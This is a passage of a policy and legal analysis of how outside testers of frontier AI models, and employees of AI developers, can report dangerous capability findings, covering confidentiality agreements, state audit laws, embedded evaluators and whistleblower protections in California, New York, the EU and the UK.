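### Access, secrecy and payment

The developer controls most of the arrangement. It picks the tester and decides which version of the model to share, for how long, and whether to leave the safeguards on. In the United States, it can also choose not to use outside testers at all. A tester that wants more time has little bargaining power, except that the developer may want to name a respected outsider in its system card.

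Testers sign confidentiality agreements because they see a product that competitors have not seen, and sometimes details of how the developer built it. According to OpenAI's 2025 post on external testing, its outside assessors sign such agreements, and the company reviews what they plan to publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol went further by requiring OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the text. A right to review a draft lets a developer point out a mistake or a leaked secret, but a right to approve it also lets the developer hold it back until after the release. METR did publish its account, so OpenAI approved it.

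Confidentiality agreements normally cover disclosure to anyone outside the two parties, including a private warning to a government biosecurity agency. Most make an exception for disclosures that the law compels, but no law compels a tester to disclose a biological finding. The tester would need a clause that lets it warn the authorities voluntarily. Outsiders cannot easily check whether such clauses exist, because METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute do not appear to have published a full access agreement with any developer.

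Payment is another source of pressure. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that no payment depends on the results. Even so, a paid tester has a reason to stay on good terms with the client, who decides whether to hire the tester again. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models. An unpaid tester avoids this pressure but still depends on the company for access to its next model.

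If the developer does nothing about an alarming result, the tester can object in writing, ask to speak to more senior people, or offer to repeat the test. It can also turn down the next contract or ask for permission to tell a government. If none of this works, it has to either stay silent or break the agreement and risk a lawsuit. A court might decline to enforce a contract against someone who had privately warned a public authority about a weapons risk. But a small nonprofit that relied on this would risk its budget and its access to every other developer's models.

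### When results come out

Two reports from 2026 were published only after customers had access to the models. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, and the UK institute reported on 28 September how a pre-release version had behaved in simulated cyberattacks. SecureBio's "pre-release" report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes tests run after the model's limited release, so it must also have been published later.

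Neither delay is evidence that anyone suppressed a result. Testers need time to check their work, and they cannot fully test the final safeguards until the developer finishes them. The developer may have heard the results privately much earlier. But anyone relying on the published reports would have seen them too late to object to the release.

### Testers inside government

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the government has a worrying result as soon as the institute's staff record it. A nonprofit would have to find an official willing to listen. The institute's staff may also be able to brief ministers, health officials or intelligence agencies without publishing anything. The British government may have known about Astra's behaviour well before 28 September.

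The institute's freedom to share results depends partly on what it has promised developers, and those terms do not appear to be public. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's testing office. Officials with legal powers work in the same department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, but no statute requires the office to pass an alarming result on to them.

Both institutes depend on voluntary access. If either's test results regularly led to orders against the companies that supplied the models, those companies might stop supplying them. A government tester therefore has some of the same reasons for discretion as a private one. Its advantage is that it can keep findings from the public and still share them with the rest of the government.

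### What the state audit laws require

Illinois and California have both passed laws about outside auditors, but neither state's law requires them to warn the state. The laws also mostly concern governance auditors, who check whether a company follows its rules, rather than people such as biosecurity testers, who check what a model can do. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes governance audits from audits of AI systems, which it calls "risk evaluations".

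Illinois's audit requirement is part of SB 315. California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and AB 1405 became law the same day.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor assesses | Whether a large developer follows its safety framework and meets its disclosure duties | Controls and processes that a company needs in order to comply with state law | The risks of an AI system or model |
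| Must a developer hire one? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Key date | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | The state must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| What the state receives | A redacted audit report, from the developer | Details about the auditor | The auditor's annual report on its methods, governance and funding |
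| Must the auditor report a dangerous capability to the state? | No | No | No |

#### Illinois

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations in general. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so although the auditor would look at how the developer's framework deals with incidents, the act does not require a separate check that the developer reported every one.

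The auditor has a right to see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, forbid copying and note-taking, and impose confidentiality. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

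The auditor then writes its report for the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer faces penalties for a missing audit or report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that notices a danger and tells no one else.

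A biological finding could still appear in an audit. If the developer had promised in its framework to add safeguards after such a result and had not done so, the auditor would have to describe the deviation and the reason for it. But audits are annual, so the state might read about the finding a year or more after the tester made it, and the developer could redact details that threatened public safety. Such redactions make sense in the copy on the website, but less sense in the copy sent to the officials responsible for public safety.

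#### California

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors rather than developers. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a registered auditor to give its client a signed report with the results, the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep these records for at least ten years but need not send them to the state.

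The law provides a way for anyone to report an auditor's misconduct to the state, and an auditor cannot stop its employees from using it. The law has no equivalent for auditors to report their clients.

An earlier version of the law would have banned auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted law has no such ban, so disclosure depends on the contract. This is slightly better for testers, who can at least negotiate a contract.

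It is unclear whether AB 1405 covers biological testing. The 2025 version, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, applied only to audits that a state statute required. The final wording is broader and includes any audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of how accurately a model answers questions about viruses would probably fall outside it. A test of the model's refusals might fall inside, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and a developer may promise in its framework that those refusals work. SecureBio does both kinds of testing and might have to register for the refusal tests.

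SB 813 fits a biosecurity tester better. The bill, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides for "independent verification organizations", which the state designates for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Nobody has to hire one, and clients may pay market rates.

A designated organisation must report to the state and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its methods, changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to its original application. It doesn't have to include serious findings, so an organisation could find that a model helps people make weapons and still file a complete and accurate report that omits this.

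### What California dropped from SB 53

In the summer of 2025, California considered rules that would have changed the tester's position much more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the bill as it stood that July and adds amendments of its own. One amendment would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. The auditors would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, as in Illinois, so the loss of the audits matters less for findings than it may seem.

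Another provision that did not become law targeted confidentiality agreements. It would have barred large developers from using a contract to stop an organisation that helped them assess catastrophic risk from going to the attorney general or a federal authority. The organisation, or any of its employees, would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk or broke the law's transparency rules. A test result could have met that standard even if no incident or violation had occurred.

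The provision permitted reporting but did not require it. It also did not stop the developer from retaliating against the organisation, for example by never hiring it again. But it would have removed the main legal obstacle for a tester that had already decided to speak. The version that the California Legislature passed protects "covered employees" instead.

The July bill would also have made developers publish the results of risk assessments by contracted testers. Developers would have had to disclose how much access each tester got before release, whether the tester was independent, and whether they had restricted what it could tell the public or government officials. The final law requires summaries, from which readers may learn that a tester took part, but not how long it had to test or whether it had agreed to keep its findings confidential.

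### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

An embedded evaluator could learn things that an ordinary tester with a few days' access cannot, such as whether the developer's own staff had reproduced a result, or who had decided to dismiss it. In a dispute about biological uplift, that would help show whether the developer dismissed the result for scientific reasons or just to meet a release date.

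What these evaluators may tell outsiders is less clear than what they may see. The most specific term made public requires Apollo Research to involve OpenAI when an OpenAI employee approaches the assessor without clearance. That term covers information from employees. It does not settle whether Apollo could report its own observations to a government, or whether OpenAI could stop it.

Both pledges are voluntary, so a company can narrow or end them, subject to anything it has signed. To help evaluators report findings, an agreement would have to name an authority they may contact without first asking the company, and protect their access afterwards. Otherwise, evaluators might see more than any earlier tester and still be unable to report it.

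### Should testers have a duty to report?

The first argument for requiring testers to report dangerous capabilities is that relying on the developer to report them is a weak safeguard, because the developer may disagree with the tester. The tester has seen the evidence and has no product to launch.

A duty to report would also protect the tester, perhaps better than permission would. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures required by law, so the agreement would no longer prevent the tester from reporting. If every tester had to report, a developer would know that a tester who reported had no choice, and it would gain nothing by looking for one with a reputation for keeping quiet. Auditors of financial accounts already have limited duties of this kind, and the FRONTIER Act would create one for licensed auditors of the very largest AI developers.

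However, a reporting duty could leave the government with less information, because developers could respond by giving testers less to find. A developer might do its biology testing in-house, shorten the access period, ask an outsider to test only the safeguards, or hire a tester in a country without the duty. The tester might also avoid the experiment most likely to produce a reportable result.

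Gruetzemacher and colleagues raised concerns in 2023 about perverse incentives and the limited independence of evaluators. Their list of publicly known outside evaluators, which they did not claim was complete, had six names, and only one, the RAND Corporation, worked on biological risks. In such a small market, a developer that drops a well-known biology tester has few credible replacements, and people will notice. But the tester also has only a handful of possible clients, so it has a strong reason not to offend any of them.

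A duty to report could also produce false alarms. If the law punished silence but not unnecessary reports, a cautious tester would report every doubtful result. Charnock and colleagues warn that short, restricted tests can overestimate a capability, which makes false alarms more likely. An agency could reduce the harm by accepting brief confidential notices and asking the developer to reply, but someone would still have to read every notice.

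No jurisdiction seems to have tried such a duty for AI testers, so we can only guess how developers would react. The objection is convincing for the United States, where developers can stop inviting testers whenever they like. It is weaker in Europe, because a signatory of the Code of Practice normally needs independent evaluators for a new flagship model and would have to explain to the AI Office why it had none.

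It would be sensible to free testers to report first, and later to require reporting only where outside testing is itself compulsory. California's abandoned clause would be a good start, with a ban on retaliation added. It would give developers less reason to avoid outside testers than a duty to report would, because most results would still stay between the developer and the tester. But it would help only testers willing to use it, and some would stay silent to protect their chances of another contract.

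### The running case from the tester's side

On day 0, when the tester gets its result, it has already signed a confidentiality agreement and has no legal duty to tell anyone but its client. It should give the developer the full result in writing that day, including its reasons and doubts. A written record would make it harder for the developer to claim later that it didn't understand how serious the result was.

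When the developer disputes the finding, the tester can ask for permission to share it with the Commerce Department's testing office or the UK institute. Either might already have the model and could check the result with little explanation. If the developer refuses and the agreement doesn't allow voluntary warnings to authorities, the tester must stay silent or risk a breach of contract, and it has less than 30 days to decide.

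The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given the tester a third option, which was to report to California's attorney general on day 0 if it had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic risk. The model's help with one laboratory task might not have qualified, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk required a material contribution to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. But if the tester had reasonable cause, the developer could not have used the confidentiality agreement to stop the report.

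On day 30 the developer publishes its transparency report, and the tester can compare it with its own findings. If the developer wrote that outside testing had raised no serious concerns, it might have made a materially false statement in breach of SB 53. The tester would then have evidence of a possible violation as well as of a risk. The tester can point this out before the release, while the developer can still change the text.

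Illinois's audit would not help in October 2026, because the first audits are due in 2028. If the case took place in October 2028, the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework when it rejected the result. The state might learn the answer a year later, from a redacted report sent by the developer.

If the UK institute had run the test instead, British officials could have known on day 0. They could have alerted other parts of the government, as far as their agreement with the developer allowed. They could also have pressed the developer to wait, but could not have ordered it to. An embedded evaluator might know by day 10 that the developer's own biologists agreed with the tester, but still need the developer's permission to say so.

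## Who does whistleblower law protect?

If the developer and the tester both keep a finding to themselves, someone who works for one of them may still tell the authorities. That person could be fired or sued for breaching confidentiality, and may struggle to find another job in a small industry. Whistleblower laws reduce those risks, but several mainly protect people who report violations, and a dangerous capability can exist without any violation.

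| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | What a retaliating employer risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers' employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similar colleague who can investigate | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees |
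| California, general law | Any employee | A violation of law | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Lawsuit; penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A manager or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages; penalty of up to $10,000 |
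| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, a national authority or an EU body; sometimes the public | Compensation, and penalties that each country sets |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees and many other workers | A likely danger to health or safety, a crime or a breach of a legal obligation | The employer, the organisation at fault or a listed regulator; sometimes others | Compensation without a cap |
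| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | A security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a poor response to a danger | The employer, Congress or the Justice Department | Reinstatement and double back pay |

### California

SB 53 added its employee protections to California's Labor Code. An older section of the code, 1102.5, already protected any employee who reports a violation of law, so there are now two tiers of protection.

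Under the older statute, any employee may tell a government agency that a developer has violated SB 53. LawAI explains that violations include failing to report a critical safety incident, ignoring the company's own safety framework and making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who knew only that a test had produced an alarming result would have no violation to report. If the company had promised extra safeguards at that level of capability and then failed to add them, the engineer could report the broken promise and use the test result as evidence.

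"Covered employees", who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a danger that breaks no law. They need reasonable cause to believe, but not proof, that the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The danger must come from a risk on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. A biologist on the developer's safety team who had studied a tester's result and found it sound might meet that standard, but it would be harder to meet if the result covered only a single laboratory task.

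It is also unclear who is covered. LawAI notes that the employee rules define a critical safety incident to include theft of a model's weights that causes only property loss. A broad reading would therefore cover information security staff, while a narrow one would cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. An employee has to guess which reading a court would choose before deciding whether to report.

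#### Where a covered employee can go

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, questions whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress and whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one. California's is the more natural reading, because the act lets covered employees use a hotline that the state's attorney general runs. The Commerce Department's testing office should qualify as a federal authority, and it has staff who could understand a biological finding.

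The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although it receives developers' incident reports. A covered employee could report a violation there under the older statute, but would have no clear protection for reporting a danger that involves no violation. LawAI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. A protected report might therefore reach an official who could do little about it before the release.

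Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously through an internal process. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Sharing reports with directors could help if middle managers had kept a tester's result from the board. But if an employee reported internally on day 0 of the running case, the first monthly update might arrive on the day of the release, and the directors might hear even later.

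Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team, and LawAI points out that the act does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify the person who made a report. LawAI also notes that an employee may use the channel in good faith, but is protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, be fired for it, and have no claim.

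#### Remedies

An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The court must consider whether denying the order would discourage other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

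California can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation of its whistleblower law, 1% of the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. LawAI thinks this fine will not deter large developers, but that a retaliation lawsuit might. Luskin is less sure about lawsuits, because SB 53 does not spell out back pay or compensatory damages and allows companies to require arbitration instead of a court case.

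#### Contractors and testers

According to California State Assembly analyses, an early version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, but amendments later removed contractors. LawAI notes that evaluation providers therefore get no protection for reporting a danger or helping a government investigation. A contractor who worked full-time for one developer for a long period might persuade a court that they were really an employee, but the staff of an outside testing organisation would have a weaker argument.

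Those staff are employees of the tester, so section 1102.5 still protects them against their own employer if they report a violation. Its wording is not limited to violations by the employer, so it could protect a tester's scientist who reports the developer's misleading statement. The section does not stop the developer from ending its work with the tester afterwards.

#### How good is the California law?

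LawAI considers SB 53 a partial success on whistleblowing. It welcomes the wider range of problems that employees can now report, especially false statements about safety, but criticises the high threshold for catastrophic risk and the exclusion of contractors. Luskin says the law is "all but unusable for whistleblowers" because companies will use its vague definitions to prolong lawsuits. She notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial regulation law, sets no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation.

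Luskin understates the protection for ordinary employees when she finds it unclear what the act means by preserving existing whistleblower law. The text expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of SB 53. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* also understates the protection by limiting it to harm that has already happened or predictions of a rogue AI or enormous damage. The law also protects reports of violations and of help with biological weapons. The article reports that several early supporters of the law regret how much the legislature narrowed its protections.

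Critics are right about SB 53's main weakness in handling findings of dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that the law leaves the reporting of specific catastrophic risks to a vaguely defined group of employees, since developers have no duty to report them until harm has occurred. A company may therefore comply with the law without disclosing a finding, and an employee who reports it could lose their career if they misjudge the law.

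### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is better suited to findings of dangerous capabilities because it protects an employee who reasonably believes that an activity, policy or practice of the employer poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if that conduct is lawful. According to LawAI, New York's law, unlike California's, also covers contractors and can apply when there is a significant danger to only one person. It covers every industry and was in force well before the state's frontier AI law.

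Employees can report to a manager or to a wide range of public bodies, including Congress and federal agencies. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. They can skip this step in some circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe that a supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it. An employee of the developer in the running case could probably rely on that exception, because the company has already rejected the tester's result.

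The law defines contractors as individuals who do work for the employer's business and have no employees of their own. A freelance virologist hired by a developer to question its model would probably qualify. A scientist employed by a testing organisation would have more trouble getting protection, because the dangerous practice must be the employer's, and here the employer's client plans to release the model.

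A court can order reinstatement and back pay. It can also award punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. The separate civil penalty is capped at $10,000, as in California.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects far more people than California does. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. They can report a breach at another organisation they deal with through work, so a scientist at an outside tester can report the developer.

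The Directive's definition of retaliation also suits outside testers, because it includes blacklisting someone across an industry, causing a loss of business, and cancelling a contract for services. The Directive also protects the organisation a whistleblower works for. If a developer cancelled a testing organisation's contract because one of its scientists had gone to the authorities, the organisation could seek a remedy. But only a human being can be a "reporting person" under the Directive, so an organisation that sent the report in its own name would have a weaker claim than one whose scientist sent it.

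In court, a whistleblower must show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The Directive leaves penalties to each country but requires them to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". It also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

#### The report must concern a breach

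Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* extends the protections of the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections apply from 2 August 2026, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Before then, the Directive protected someone reporting a problem with an AI model only if the problem fell within an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

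The whistleblower still needs to connect the finding to a breach. This is easier than in California because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a developer planned to release a model without dealing seriously with evidence of biological uplift, a scientist could report a likely breach of that duty. The Directive covers reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The scientist would remain protected even if the AI Office later agreed with the developer, provided the scientist had reasonable grounds when making the report.

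The scientist's position is weaker if the developer has examined the result carefully and rejected it for scientific reasons, because Article 55 does not require a developer to accept everything a tester says. The scientist would then need some reason to think the developer's assessment was inadequate, for example that the developer had ignored the raw data or refused to repeat the test.

In their guide to the Directive, Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AI Whistleblower Initiative) identify two other uncertainties. It is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model. National laws also differ, because each country had to write the Directive into its own law, and a 2024 European Commission report found shortcomings in several countries' protection against retaliation. EU law must also govern the working relationship, so an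 American scientist on an American contract isn't protected just because the model will be sold in Europe.

Going public is a last resort. The Directive protects whistleblowers who do so if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an imminent or manifest danger, such as irreversible damage. A finding of dangerous biological capabilities shortly before a model's release might meet the second condition. The whistleblower may disclose only what seems necessary to reveal the breach, so publishing the model's laboratory instructions would be reckless both legally and practically.

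#### The AI Office's reporting tools

The AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people professionally connected to a developer of general-purpose models can report violations anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Contractors qualify, so a scientist who works for an outside tester should be able to use the channel.

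*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI approves of the design but could not verify how well these protections work. It also gave limited advice on the channel's policies, so its praise is not fully independent. People outside the EU can also use the channel, but the Directive does not protect them against retaliation, so they have to rely on confidentiality.

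Pingen reports that the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It promises feedback on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases, though it can act faster. In the running case, a scientist who reported on day 0 would know by about day 20 whether the office could take the case, but might hear nothing about the outcome until two months after the release.

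Before the AI Office opened its reporting tool, Koivula and Koch expected people to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case on. The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities, so reporting directly to the AI Office should be just as safe in law and would avoid the delay of a referral.

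A person with no professional link to a developer cannot use the whistleblower tool. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it handles complaints about AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots. It excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the rules for general-purpose models. Complainants must also give their names.

A third channel for complaints about those articles is open only to companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A firm that sells a customer-service chatbot could therefore complain that a model's developer had ignored a biological risk, but a virologist with no connection to either company could not. The firm might hesitate because the accused developer can obtain access to the file, as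 PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out. An outsider could still write to the AI Office, but would have no formal channel and no protection under the Directive.

#### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice offers some protection to people who report a danger without alleging a breach. Measure 8.3 of its Safety and Security chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. One example it gives is that the developer does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models. The person must have learned the information while working for the developer and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The wording is broad enough to include a contracted tester.

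As examples of good practice, the measure also mentions publishing such information, surveying staff on whether they feel able to raise concerns, and sending an annual reminder of the company's whistleblower policy. A signatory that punished a tester would give the AI Office a reason to doubt its risk culture, but the tester could not sue under the measure and would not automatically get its contract back.

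### The United Kingdom

The UK protects whistleblowers through the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to cover disclosures in the public interest. A worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include cases where someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". A finding that an AI model has dangerous biological capabilities fits this category even if no one has broken the law.

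The word "likely" is the main difficulty. In *Kraus v Penta* (2003), a case about breaches of legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If a tribunal applied the same test to danger, a scientist who thought that a model created a 2% chance of a major outbreak might not qualify for protection, even though that risk would be alarming. The scientist could argue that a model that gives dangerous help to many people probably endangers somebody.

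The act covers employees, agency workers and many people who personally do work under a contract, but generally not someone running an independent business. It also covers staff at the AI Security Institute, because they are civil servants. They lose protection if they commit an offence by making the disclosure, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

The law protects workers who report to their employer or, if another organisation is responsible for the problem, to that organisation. A scientist at an outside testing organisation could therefore bypass colleagues and write to the developer's senior managers. For reports to regulators, the government keeps a list of "prescribed persons" and the subjects each one handles. The list appears to have no entry dedicated to the safety of AI models. A report to the AI Security Institute from a scientist at a private testing organisation would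 then need to meet stricter conditions, including being reasonable in the circumstances. The act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious matters.

A tribunal can award uncapped compensation to an employee dismissed for making a protected disclosure. The claim is mainly against the employer, so the act protects testing firms less than the EU Directive does. It would help a scientist whose testing firm fired them to please a client, but not the firm itself if the client stopped using it.

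### The proposed US federal law

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains. It would cover reports of security vulnerabilities, AI-related violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

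The rule on inadequate responses is close to the running case, where a developer has been warned about a dangerous capability and plans to go ahead anyway. The employee would not have to show a violation of another law or a risk to more than 50 people. Both sides could still argue about whether disputing the result was an appropriate response. The bill is less clear about people who work for a contracted testing organisation than about individual contractors.

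Under the bill described in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, people could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and anyone who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement and double back pay. Luskin prefers the bill to SB 53 partly because it would also void arbitration agreements, so a company could not keep the dispute out of court.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, so it does not yet protect anyone. Like the reporting bills, it will expire with this Congress unless it passes first. It has sponsors from both parties, so it could be reintroduced in the next.

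### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

A whistleblower may be sued as well as fired. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages current and former employees from coming forward. Whether such an agreement can stop a report depends on who signed it and what the report concerns.

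In California, a developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a report that SB 53 protects or from reporting an ordinary violation of law. This overrides a nondisclosure agreement between the developer and its safety staff, but not one between the developer and an outside tester, because the tester is not a covered employee.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is also immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. A scientist working for an outside tester can rely on this immunity to report a developer's false statement. The immunity does not clearly cover a report about a dangerous model whose developer has complied with the law, and the provision does not mention claims for breach of contract.

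Securities law may also help insiders report despite a confidentiality agreement. AIWI notes that American insiders may qualify for protection under the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to obstruct such reports. But protection would depend on the company having made a misleading statement to investors about the model's safety, and the SEC is poorly placed to judge a virology test.

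The EU's rules give whistleblowers the most protection. A person who meets the Directive's conditions does not break a confidentiality agreement by reporting, and is not liable for disclosing trade secrets, as long as they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No agreement can waive this protection. Koivula and Koch say that disclosing a trade secret must also serve the public interest, but the Directive's text does not make this a separate condition. The Directive does not affect laws on classified information, so a scientist could not rely on it to disclose a biological result that a government had classified.

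In the UK, any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer is void if it would prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. This rule covers a scientist's contract with the testing organisation but not the organisation's contract with the developer, so the scientist may be free to speak while the organisation is still bound.

### Known use of these channels

There is almost no public information on how often people use these laws to report dangerous AI capabilities. The AI Office does not appear to have published the number of reports it gets through its whistleblower tool. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The EU Directive requires member states to send the European Commission annual figures on whistleblower reports, but those figures cover every subject from food safety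 to public procurement.

In the best-known complaint by AI employees, whistleblowers told the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI had made staff sign agreements that discouraged them from going to regulators. The complaint did not involve a biological finding. The lack of public cases may mean that few people have used the newer channels, or that the authorities have kept the reports they received confidential.

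### The running case: who could report safely?

Whistleblower protection depends more on a person's employer and workplace than on how dangerous the model is. In California, the person best placed to report on day 0 is an employee on the developer's safety team, who could report the tester's result to the attorney general or the Commerce Department's testing office. Commerce would be more useful because its staff may already have access to the model. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the result indicated a catastrophic risk, so it would be worth using a day or two of the 30-day period to get a lawyer's advice first.

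A product manager at the same company who saw the result by chance would have no protection for reporting the danger alone. If the developer published a misleading transparency report on day 30, the manager could report that violation, but customers would already have the model. In New York, the manager could report a substantial and specific danger to a public body before the release.

The tester's scientist in California could not safely report the finding to a government on day 0. SB 53 would not protect the scientist from the developer, and the general law would not stop the tester from firing the scientist for a report that alleged no violation. This would change if the scientist learned that the developer had broken its own framework or was making false statements about the test.

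If the scientist worked in Germany under a German contract, the AI Office's whistleblower tool would be the best route. The scientist's report should explain why the planned release would probably breach Article 55 and describe the result without hazardous laboratory details. German law, which implements the Directive, should then protect the scientist against dismissal and a lawsuit. The Directive's protection should also extend to the tester if the developer retaliated by cancelling its contract. Reporting anonymously would add some practical protection, though the developer might guess who sent the report because few people would know the result.

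A scientist in London who reasonably believed that the model was likely to endanger someone could safely raise the concern with the tester or the developer. If both dismissed it, a confidential report to the AI Security Institute would be a sensible next step, but the scientist might later have to persuade a tribunal that it was reasonable to report to the Institute.

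## How can a researcher without a contract report a finding?

An independent researcher has signed no confidentiality agreement with the developer, so they are free to tell a government, a rival company or a newspaper what a model can do. Their legal risk comes from the testing, because finding out whether a released model gives biological uplift usually means asking it for things its developer forbids users to ask for. A researcher who finds something alarming then has to work out who will accept the report and how much detail is safe to include.

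### The legal risks of testing

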